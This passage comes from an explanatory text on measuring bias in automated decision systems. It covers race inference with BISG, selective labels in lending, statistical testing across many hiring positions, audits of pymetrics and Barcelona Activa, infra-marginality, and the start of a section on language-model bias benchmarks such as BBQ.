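where the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose there are only two groups, and 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black. The person lives in an area that is home to 1 in every 100,000 White Americans and 6 in every 100,000 Black Americans. The products are in the ratio of 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 6, or 0.6 to 2.4, so the person has a 20% chance of being White and an 80% chance of being Black. The surname alone pointed the other way.

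The formula assumes that among people of the same race, a surname carries no information about where someone lives. That is false wherever relatives live near each other. A common variant, BIFSG, adds first names and needs a similar assumption about them.

BISG classifies most people correctly. *STRATA* (2025) cites an error rate of 15.1% on Florida voter records, and adds that the method often classifies members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White. Xin and colleagues applied BIFSG to 1.85 million North Carolina voters and gave each the most probable label, which was correct for 81% of them. Of the people labelled Black, 73.9% were Black, which they report as the accuracy for Black voters. But of the 433,825 voters who described themselves as Black, the method labelled 65% as Black and 32% as White.

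### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B, and the groups are the same size. An auditor's method for assigning people to groups mislabels a random 20% of each group. Of the people it labels A, 80% belong to A and 20% to B, so their approval rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. For those it labels B, the rate is 44%. The auditor therefore measures a gap of 12 percentage points instead of 20, and an impact ratio of 0.79 instead of 0.67.

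The distortion is worse when one group is small. If only 100 of 1,000 applicants belong to B, then at the same error rate, 180 members of A and 80 members of B are labelled B. Their approval rate is 53.8%, compared with 59.5% for those labelled A. The impact ratio is now 0.91, so the lender passes the four-fifths rule even though its decisions have not changed.

Collecting more records doesn't help. A larger sample only makes the auditor more certain of the wrong number.

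### How wrong labels exaggerate a gap

Random errors in group labels can only shrink a measured gap, but errors in inferred race are rarely random, because the address used to infer race is also related to income. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an invented town with two neighbourhoods. The richer one has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, so the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B. An auditor who labels people by the majority group in their neighbourhood would put everyone who got a loan in A and everyone who didn't in B, and would measure a gap of 100 percentage points instead of 40.

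In a second example, the lender still approves more people in the richer neighbourhood, but within each neighbourhood it approves members of B somewhat more often than members of A. The true gap is 10 points and the measured gap is 46.

Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities of group membership directly instead of turning them into labels. Someone with a 70% chance of belonging to A counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 of a person in B.

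| The lender's policy | True gap | Gap with labels | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the neighbourhood matters | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| B does better within each neighbourhood | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |

Weighting measures the approval gap correctly if people with the same name and address have the same chance of approval whatever their race. It understates the gap if A is approved more often than B among such people, and overstates it if B is approved more often, as in the second row.

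Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications with self-reported race. The public records have no names, so they inferred race from location alone. Labelling applicants with their most likely group exaggerated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. The exaggeration grew when they required more certainty before labelling, and a 90% cut-off excluded 63% of applications. Weighting understated the same gaps, because in most places White applicants did better than their Black and Hispanic neighbours. If an auditor has good reason to expect that pattern, the weighted figure can serve as a minimum estimate of the gap.

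Despite these problems, labelling is still used. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Meta assigns a race to users with a 50% cut-off when measuring whether different groups see its advertisements.

Xin and colleagues found both kinds of distortion in one dataset. They assigned each North Carolina voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. With self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. Misclassifying voters' race would by itself have reduced the gap to $1.71, but the gap measured with inferred race was $3.42. For Hispanic voters, inference reduced the gap slightly, from $3.55 to $3.32. Exaggeration was especially likely in this study because ZIP code helped determine both the premium and the inferred race. An insurer's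 actual prices also depend on driving records and credit, so the error in a gap measured from those prices could be smaller or in the opposite direction.

McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, correct the estimates by treating the surname as an *instrument*, something related to race that has no effect of its own on the outcome. In effect, they compare people in the same area whose surnames point to different races. The assumption is believable for the tax deduction they studied, since a surname hardly affects how much mortgage interest somebody pays. It would be a poor one for résumé screening, where the reader may react to the name.

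### Who gets a tax audit

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits tax returns to check their accuracy, but it doesn't collect taxpayers' race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used BIFSG to infer race for about 148 million returns for 2014 and estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

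The range comes from two estimates. The first uses the weighting method and gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The researchers got the second, a gap of 1.34 points, by fitting a straight line to the relationship between a taxpayer's probability of being Black and the audit rate, then comparing the two ends of the line.

The true gap lies between the two estimates if two conditions hold. First, among taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black, those who are Black are audited more often. Second, among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability of being Black are audited more often. The first condition makes the weighted estimate too low, and the second makes the line too steep. The true gap also lies between the estimates if both relationships are reversed.

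Elzayn and colleagues tested the conditions by linking tax returns to North Carolina's voter register. They found a unique match for 47% of records, about 2.5 million, and both conditions held. Six other states gave similar results, though with fewer matches. The conditions may not hold elsewhere. In the second lending example above, the relationships they describe run in opposite directions, and the true gap of 10 points is lower than either estimate. Without any such assumptions, bounds calculated from the tax data could not even establish which group faced more audits.

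Most of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and moderate incomes. Among them, the difference in audit rates was 1.96 to 2.90 percentage points, compared with 0.10 to 0.18 among everyone else.

The IRS commissioner acknowledged the disparity in 2023. The agency has since adopted a new scoring model, audited fewer people claiming the credit and begun developing two replacement models, according to its inspector general's report, *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (TIGTA, 2025). The IRS now uses BIFSG itself to check for disparities, but the inspector general found that it had set no measurable goal for reducing them, so it had no agreed way to tell whether the changes had worked.

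### Objections to inferring race

Inferring group labels can be unfair to the organisation under investigation. US regulators used BISG to support a $98 million penalty against a car-loan company in 2013, and critics in Congress and the industry questioned whether guesses about borrowers' race could justify it. Because this kind of labelling tends to exaggerate gaps in lending, the critics had reason to doubt the size of the estimated gap, but that doesn't show there was no gap.

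People may also object to an organisation guessing their race at all. They haven't agreed to it, the guess may be wrong, and someone could later use the stored guesses for another purpose, including discrimination. Osoba and colleagues accept these risks but argue that without any measurement, bias would go undetected. EU law similarly allows providers, under certain conditions, to process sensitive data to test for bias.

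LinkedIn tries to reduce the risk by never storing the estimates or giving any member a single label. Its product team holds the results of the AI system, and a separate team holds the race probabilities. The product team encrypts its results in a form that allows calculations without decryption. The other team multiplies each encrypted result by the member's probability of belonging to a group and adds up the products. It also adds up the probabilities, then disguises both totals by multiplying them by the same random number. The product team decrypts the totals and divides one by the other, which cancels the random number and leaves the group's average result. Both teams delete the individual data afterwards.

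The encryption protects members' privacy but can't make the estimates any more accurate, and Osoba and colleagues say that adjusting BISG to LinkedIn's membership remains to be done. (Their "false positive rate" also divides the wrongly flagged by everyone in the group. On that definition, the invented clinic at the start would have rates of 16% and 8% instead of 22.9% and 9.4%.)

BISG is hard to use outside the United States, partly because few other countries publish tables of surnames by race. *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces the table with lists of names of people known to belong to a group, which may be easier to find but can themselves be sensitive. Large language models can also infer ethnicity, according to *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), probably because their training texts often mention people's names alongside their ethnicity or religion.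 That could help auditors in countries without good census tables. It also lets anyone with a list of names make the same inference, so a deployer that declines to infer race for an audit does little to keep that information private.

### When outcomes exist only for some people

An auditor who knows everyone's group may still not know everyone's outcome. This problem of selective labels, which made a coeliac disease model impossible to test, is especially clear in lending, where a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it gives them a loan. In this invented example, two groups of 1,000 people apply for loans.

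| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, and repaid | 540 | 360 |
| Approved, and defaulted | 60 | 40 |
| Rejected | 400 | 600 |

In both groups, 90% of borrowers repaid, but this doesn't show that the lender treats the groups equally. The applicants with the strongest complaint are those who would have repaid but didn't get a loan. Their share of all creditworthy applicants is the false negative rate, which can't be calculated from this table because it doesn't show how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

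A common shortcut is to assume that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with similar records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two assumptions that estimates made this way need. One is that, among people with the same recorded information, approval is unrelated to whether they would repay. The other is that everyone has some chance of approval.

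The first assumption fails if a loan officer learned something in an interview and didn't record it. Approved and rejected applicants who look identical in the data may then differ in how likely they are to repay. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), ignoring such information leads to misleading evaluations. The second assumption is rarely reasonable, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), because some people are such obvious rejections that outcomes are never observed for anyone similar.

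One way to handle missing outcomes is to treat agreement among experts as evidence. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) combines observed outcomes with human decisions in cases where experts would consistently decide the same way. The method did well in most of the paper's simulations, but it is risky for auditing bias because loan officers who share a prejudice will also agree with each other.

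### Bounds on what nobody observed

An auditor can calculate the lowest and highest possible error rates without guessing the missing outcomes. In the lending example, anywhere from none to all of the 400 rejected applicants in group A might have repaid. If all of them would have, the lender rejected 400 of 940 creditworthy applicants, or 43%. For group B, the highest possible rate is 600 of 960, or 62%. The false negative rate is therefore between 0% and 43% for A and between 0% and 62% for B, so either group could have fared worse.

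Further assumptions narrow the ranges. Suppose the auditor is confident that at least half of the rejected applicants in each group would have repaid, but less than the 90% repayment rate among approved applicants. The share of creditworthy applicants the lender turned away is then between 27% and 40% in group A and between 45% and 60% in group B. The ranges no longer overlap, so the auditor can conclude that the share was larger in group B.

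The conclusion is only as reliable as the evidence for "at least half". An auditor might get that evidence from another lender that accepts riskier customers, or from credit records that show how rejected applicants handled other debts. If the true figure for group B were 20%, the lender would have turned away only 25% of the group's creditworthy applicants. Publishing the assumption next to the range at least lets critics see it and challenge it.

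### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Lenient officials' decisions reveal outcomes that stricter colleagues would never see. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used this idea to study judges' pretrial release decisions. The method requires cases to reach officials more or less at random, as they do in some courts, because otherwise the lenient judges may get the easier cases.

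Suppose that the lender in the example has two loan officers, each of whom receives 1,000 randomly chosen applicants from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict officer: approved (defaulted) | 600 (60) | 400 (40) |
| Lenient officer: approved (defaulted) | 700 (90) | 500 (50) |
| Difference: approved (defaulted) | 100 (30) | 100 (10) |

The lenient officer approves 100 more people in each group. Of these, 30 default in group A and 10 in group B. So the strict officer is rejecting much safer borrowers in group B than in group A. Group B appears to face a higher standard, even though 10% of the strict officer's borrowers default in each group.

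This reasoning assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one approves. Otherwise, the differences in the bottom row reflect both applicants only the lenient officer would approve and applicants only the strict one would approve. The table also gives no information about the 300 people in A and 500 in B whom even the lenient officer rejects.

The lender can use the same data to test a model. It takes the lenient officer's 700 approvals in group A, removes the 100 that the model rates riskiest, and counts defaults among the remaining 600. If there are fewer than 60, the model has done better than the strict officer at the same approval rate. The lender can then repeat the test for group B. This tests the model only as a second check on the lenient officer's approvals. A model working alone might approve people the lenient officer turned away, and the lender doesn't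 know whether they would have repaid.

### Approving some cases at random

The most direct remedy is to collect the missing outcomes. If the lender approves a random 60 of the 600 rejected applicants in group B and 42 of them repay, it can estimate that about 420 of the 600 would have repaid. The false negative rate for group B is then about 54%, though with only 60 loans it could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 58%. That range is still far narrower than the bounds, and the estimate doesn't depend on what the loan officers knew.

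The 18 loans that went bad hurt the borrowers as well as the lender. The lender can reduce this harm by making the loans small, or by giving applicants close to the cut-off a higher chance of approval and weighting the results accordingly. But if it gives the lowest-ranked applicants no chance of approval, their outcomes stay unknown. In some settings the risk of harm is too great. For example, few courts would release defendants at random to find out who commits a crime.

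The IRS already collects data of this kind. Its ordinary audits reveal underreported tax only on the returns it chose to check, so it also audits a random sample that represents each part of the population in known proportions. Elzayn and colleagues used 71,878 of these random audits to simulate other ways of selecting people who claim the tax credit for audit, without changing the total number of audits.

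| How the IRS selects returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest predicted underreporting of all taxes | 0.45% | 1.71% |

A model that predicts overclaimed credits nearly reproduces the actual disparity. A model that predicts all underreported tax reverses it, because the claimants who underreport the most tend to have substantial business income, and people with such income are disproportionately not Black. As with the hospital tool that predicted cost, the choice of target accounts for much of the gap. Without random audits, the researchers could not have tested the second model, because they wouldn't have known how much tax was underreported on returns the IRS had ignored.

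The IRS would detect more unpaid tax if it changed the target, but each audit would cost more. Elzayn and colleagues put the average cost at $369.70 for a return with substantial business income and $23.09 for other returns that claim the credit. The IRS might therefore have to do fewer audits, at least at first.

### When the recorded outcome is itself biased

Random approval fills in missing outcomes, but it doesn't help if the organisation records outcomes differently for different groups. Arrest records are the standard example. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups commit an offence, and police arrest 100 of the offenders in group A but only 50 in group B. A perfect tool would flag only the 200 offenders in each group. An auditor who used arrests to measure offending would calculate a false positive rate of 11% for A (100 of 900) and 16% for B (150 of 950), and would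 wrongly conclude that the tool was biased against B, the group that police watch less closely.

A tool that predicted arrests perfectly would show no errors in either group, yet it would flag group A twice as often for the same behaviour. Releasing defendants at random wouldn't reveal this, because the police would still decide whose offences to record.

Even the random tax audits can miss underreported income, and Elzayn and colleagues note that their results would be distorted if this happened more often for one race than another. They expect the problem to be small among people who claim the credit, because the known cases of missed income are concentrated among the highest earners.

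The auditor needs a second measure whose errors have a different cause. Obermeyer and colleagues compared medical costs with blood tests, and surveys that ask people about crimes they have suffered can provide a similar check on arrests. If there is no such measure, the auditor can at least calculate how unequal the recording would have to be to explain the gap. In the arrest example, if both groups offended at the same rate, police would have to catch offenders in group A at twice the rate of those in group B. People who know how police patrol the two areas can then judge whether that is plausible.

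## How pooling and sample size change an audit's result

Even an auditor who knows everyone's group and outcome has to decide which records to count together. Suppose a hiring system screens 100 applicants from each of two groups for each of two jobs. It recommends 40 from group A and 60 from group B for one job, and the reverse for the other. The less favoured group has an impact ratio of 0.67 in each job. If the auditor pools the jobs, the system recommends 100 of 200 applicants from each group, and the impact ratio is 1.0.

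Pooling can also create a disparity. Suppose the system recommends 80% of each group's applicants for an easy job and 20% for a hard one. If 80 of A's 100 applicants apply for the hard job and 80 of B's 100 apply for the easy one, the pooled rates are 32% and 68%. The impact ratio is 0.47, although both groups have the same recommendation rate for each job.

It usually makes sense to start at the level where somebody chooses between applicants, such as one job at one employer. But each job has fewer applicants than the pooled data, so chance affects the result more.

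### Telling a gap from chance

The usual check is a two-proportion z-test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups together. For each job in the opening example, z is 2.83. If the system treated the groups alike, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, so auditors call a result outside that range statistically significant. With the same rates but 20 applicants per group, z would be 1.26.

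A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the groups fared equally. With 20 applicants per group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 50 percentage points against the less favoured group to 10 points in its favour. In a very large sample, even a small gap can be significant. If the system recommends 50% of 100,000 applicants from one group and 49% of 100,000 from another, z is about 4.5, but few people would act on an impact ratio of 0.98.

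The US employment guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) allow for both problems. A ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant. A ratio above 0.8 may count if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". (On 8 December 2026 the commission that enforces employment discrimination law voted to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Employers can still be liable for disparate impact.)

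An auditor can also combine evidence from small jobs without pooling their applicants. If ten jobs each have a z-score of 1.26 in the same direction, adding the scores and dividing by √10 gives 4.0, which is strong evidence of a consistent pattern. In the opening example this method gives zero, because the two jobs' scores cancel.

### Testing many jobs at once

An auditor who tests 1,000 jobs with no real disparity should still expect about 50 significant results at the 5% level. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a common remedy, limits the expected share of false alarms among the jobs an auditor flags.

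The method uses each job's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the system treated the groups alike. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a limit for each, equal to 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. For ten jobs, the limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on. The auditor then finds the largest p-value within its limit and reports that job and every job ranked before it.

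Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, and the other five are above 0.05. Five jobs would look significant if each were tested alone, but only three remain significant after the correction, because 0.03 and 0.04 exceed their limits of 0.020 and 0.025.

### Four million applications through one vendor

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) applied these tests to 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people. All went through pymetrics, which builds hiring algorithms for other firms. The data run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but couldn't veto their findings.

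Applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and applicants who score above 0.5 get a recommendation. The researchers count applicants without a recommendation as rejected, because positions received 2,404 applications on average and recruiters can't read them all. They did not observe whom the employers interviewed or hired.

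Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio, for Black applicants relative to White applicants, is therefore 0.90. With so many applications, the gap between these two groups has a z-score of about 40, but the ratio is well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. This agrees with an earlier analysis in which pymetrics's own researchers pooled results from many positions and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US employment law.

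Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only where the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications sent to the positions in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
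| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The correction removes most of the Hispanic cases but only 40% of the Black ones. A position that drops out may still have a real disparity, since the correction only raises the standard of evidence when there are many tests. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected results may matter just as much in law enforcement, because a regulator can choose which employers to investigate.

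For Black and Asian applicants, the last column is larger than the share of positions, probably in part because a test is more likely to detect a gap in a position with many applicants. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most-recommended group, another 11,513 Black and 29,320 Asian applications would have gone forward.

Grouping positions by occupation hid most of the disparities again. Pooled ratios fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, for Black and Asian applicants. New York City's guidance on bias audits nevertheless appears to let vendors merge data from different positions and employers.

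These gaps are surprising because pymetrics tries to remove adverse impact from each model before releasing it. They may arise because a job's applicants differ from the people in the data used to check its model, but the study doesn't test this.

About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask. The researchers did not have applicants' names and did not try to infer race. They expect the true number of affected applications to be higher than their count, which seems right because the count leaves out people with no recorded race. The share of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower among the positions they couldn't test.

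Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, says that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions with adverse impact against them. The correct figure for applicants is 30.7%; 26% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to those positions. The summary also says that the tools "increase racial bias", but the study has no data on how these employers would have screened applicants without the tools.

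### The same people rejected everywhere

Group selection rates don't show whether the same individuals keep getting rejected. Suppose two employers each reject 40% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, 16% of the people who apply to both will be rejected by both. If both use the same model, 40% will be.

Bommasani and colleagues compared the share of people rejected from every position they applied to with the share expected if the decisions were independent. The actual share was higher for every number of applications. Of people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all of them, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so that 4% is about 21 people. The figure for four applications is much more reliable because it comes from 35,712 people.

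In a few cases, the reason was that employers shared 42 of the models. More often, different models scored the same game results, which pymetrics stores and reuses for 330 days.

Some applicants may also be weak candidates whom any employer would reject, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality. For comparison, they used an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that experiment closely matched what independent decisions would produce. But the experimenters had designed the applications to be equally appealing, so the experiment had no weak candidates for every company to reject. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the repeated rejection at pymetrics comes from sharing a vendor.

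The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52, so nobody in this sample was unsuitable for every job by the models' standards. But an applicant who chose jobs that shared applicants with their earlier choices would have to apply to 25 to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%. If the decisions were independent, ten applications would be enough.

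### A public employment service in Barcelona

Pooling can also hide where in a hiring process a gap arises. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited Barcelona Activa, a city agency that finds candidates for employers using a commercial platform called TalentClue. The process has seven stages, and the data cover about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022.

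1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns the matching profiles.
6. The analyst chooses a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference isn't statistically significant. Shortlisting was less even.

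| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Galdón-Clavell presents this as evidence that overall parity can mask disparities. It can, but the comparison also switches from hiring to shortlisting, so pooling can't account for all of the contrast. The hiring figures are also less reliable because the agency doesn't systematically collect employers' final decisions. Men's overall shortlisting rate, 11.89%, is higher than their rate in any salary band, so many vacancies must have had no recorded salary.

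The largest gap by age was among candidates aged 46 to 55, where the agency shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women. The audit describes the gap as widening with age, but it was smaller at ages 36 to 45, where women's shortlisting rate was 93% of men's, than at 26 to 35, where the figure was 87%.

People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, but the data contain none of them. No impact ratio could reveal this, because a group with no records has no selection rate. The auditor found this gap only by comparing the candidates with official labour statistics. Chance can't explain a complete absence from so large a dataset. The agency may not have registered older people, searches may have excluded them, or somebody may have removed their records. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by age and sex, but the agency has no record of when they did so.

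The data contain only 285 entries for non-binary candidates and others outside the two main gender categories. The agency shortlisted 3.51% of these, or about ten, which is less than a third of the rate for men. With so few entries, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 6%, but even 6% is only half the men's rate. The audit reports that the agency forwarded none of these candidates to employers, but forwarding was rare for everyone, so the zero is weak evidence of a disparity. Even at the 0.518% rate for Spanish candidates, 285 entries would produce only one or two referrals on average, and none about a quarter of the time.

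Pooling five years of data also hides how the gender gap in shortlisting changed. It shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate halved from about 18% to 9%. A lower overall rate would shrink the gap in percentage points even if women's chances relative to men's stayed the same. But if the groups were similar in size, women were shortlisted at about 70% of men's rate in 2017 and about 87% in 2022, so their relative position seems to have improved.

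The audit can't show whether TalentClue, the analysts or differences between candidates caused the gaps. TalentClue's maker didn't disclose how the platform matches and ranks people, and the dataset didn't include candidates' qualifications, skills or work experience. The significance tests also treat every pairing as separate evidence, although the same person can appear in many pairings. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, an auditing organisation, and the study uses Eticas's method. The study's conclusion that organisations need broader, continuous audits may be right, but an independent team should test whether the method finds more than simpler ones.

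### Smaller and smaller groups

A test of women and a test of Black applicants can both miss a disparity that mainly affects Black women, so auditors also examine *intersectional groups*, which combine characteristics such as race and sex. Each added characteristic divides the sample into smaller groups. The average pymetrics position would have about 970 applicants with a known race. Dividing them equally among four races, two sexes and five age bands would leave about 24 people per group.

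More groups also make the four-fifths rule harder to pass. The rule compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate, and the highest of eight rates tends to be higher than the highest of four, even if only by chance. In the pymetrics data, the average impact ratio was 0.84 for Black applicants, but 0.80 for Black women and 0.81 for Black men. The selection rates for these two subgroups (53% and 52%) lie on either side of the 52.5% rate for Black applicants overall, so at least part of the drop in the ratios must come from the change of comparison group. An auditor can avoid this by using the same reference group throughout.

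### The same rule with different error rates

A gap between groups can be real, large and statistically significant even when the system applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose a lender accurately estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and approves anyone whose chance is at least 50%. Each group has 100 applicants, and the groups differ only in how many applicants have each level of risk.

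| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 90% chance of repaying | 50 | 20 |
| Applicants with a 60% chance | 30 | 30 |
| Applicants with a 30% chance | 20 | 50 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 50% |
| Repayment rate among borrowers | 79% | 72% |
| Creditworthy applicants rejected (false negative rate) | 9% | 29% |

Both groups face the same 50% threshold, but the approval and false negative rates suggest bias against B, while the repayment rates suggest bias against A, whose borrowers repay more often, as if they had faced a higher threshold. Statisticians call this problem *infra-marginality*. The rates average over everyone, including people far from the threshold, so they depend on the distribution of risk as well as the threshold. *The problem of infra-marginality in outcome tests for discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2017) explains how this can mislead studies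 of lending, hiring and policing.

*A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) proposes combining two of these measures. Their test finds discrimination against a group only if its members are approved less often and those who are approved repay more often. In the example, B has a lower approval rate but also a lower repayment rate, so the test finds no evidence of a double standard.

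They prove that when both signs are present, the group does face a higher threshold, provided that the group's share of applicants steadily rises or steadily falls as the chance of repaying rises. In the example, A's share rises from 29% to 50% to 71%. The condition held approximately in data on lending, bail, police searches and law school admissions.

Gaebler and Goel got different results from two tests of 2.8 million police stops in California. When they compared only how often searches found something, the results suggested discrimination against White people in a third of the large police agencies. The combined test instead found widespread discrimination against Black and Hispanic people.

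Infra-marginality doesn't justify every gap in error rates. The lender in the example knows each applicant's true chance of repaying, but a real system may underestimate it for one group or predict the wrong target. People may also disagree about whether an accurate system should preserve a difference between groups. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate hypothetical cancer prediction systems. When models trained separately on two racial groups differed in accuracy, participants tended to think it fairer for a joint system to keep that difference than to equalise accuracy. The researchers recruited mainly through university and data science networks, so patients or the wider public might well answer differently.

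### When a gap calls for action

Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, offer a procedure for deciding whether to mitigate a measured gap, collect more data, monitor the system or take no immediate action. The decision depends on the gap's size and statistical uncertainty, the number of people in the affected group, and the downsides of acting or waiting.

One paper applied a new audit procedure to 38 audits of benchmark datasets. A rule based only on the size of the gap recommended mitigation in 32 of them, while the new procedure recommended mitigation in 8, collecting more data in 20 and monitoring in 4. In simulations, where the true disparity was known, the procedure reduced false alarms from 37% to 4% and missed bias from 16% to 5%. It did worse when serious bias was rare, because it delayed action too long to gather evidence. The right decisions in the 38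 benchmark audits are unknown, so those audits don't show that recommending mitigation in 8 cases was better than recommending it in 32.

The system also continues to affect people while auditors wait for more data. In Barcelona, it might take years to collect enough records to measure the gap for non-binary candidates precisely, but the agency could find out much sooner whether its analysts' use of the sex filter removes these candidates from searches. A simple check like this needs less evidence to justify it than replacing the system does.

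Before changing a system, a deployer will often want to know whether a legitimate difference between the groups explains the gap. *Omitted and included variable bias in tests for disparate impact* warns that an auditor can adjust for too little or too much. Leaving out relevant experience could make a fair hiring process look biased, while adjusting for everything the employer considers could hide the effect of an irrelevant requirement, such as an unbroken work history. The paper proposes using all the available information to estimate how well each decision would turn out, then adjusting only for that estimate. This requires a clear, measurable goal, and the estimate will carry over any bias in the outcome records.

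Before the audit, a deployer can decide which groups to compare, at what level, and how large a gap would prompt action. It can also calculate how many records it needs. For example, if its system recommends 60% of the most-selected group and the deployer wants an 80% chance of detecting a true impact ratio of 0.8, the audit needs about 270 applicants from each group.

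## Measuring bias in language models put to a particular use

Each pymetrics model assessed applicants for one job, so an auditor could test it on those applicants. A large language model, which writes text in reply to written instructions, can be used for many different tasks. One employer may use it to screen résumés, another to draft adverts, and a parent to write a bedtime story. The instructions and any documents that come with them make up the *prompt*, and changing any part of it can alter how the model treats different groups.

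The effect of a model's bias also depends on how the deployer turns its answers into decisions. Suppose a model scores résumés out of 100 and takes off two points when the name suggests group B. An employer that interviews everyone above 50 will see little effect if few candidates score near 50. An employer that interviews the top 10 of 500 may see a large one if dozens of candidates score within two points of the cut-off. Neither employer could learn much about its own hiring from a single bias figure for the model.

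Researchers mostly test for bias with question benchmarks, paired inputs, realistic writing tasks and real conversations. Tests that are closer to real use generally cost more and are harder for others to repeat.

### Question benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that anyone can run on any model. A widely used one for bias, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. According to Stanford AIMS's *BBQ*, each question comes in two versions, one that leaves out the information needed to answer it and one that includes it. The first version might describe an old man and a young man at a ticket machine and ask which of them couldn't use it. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype. The second version would add that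 the young man kept pressing the wrong button, so a model that still picks the old man is following the stereotype despite the evidence.

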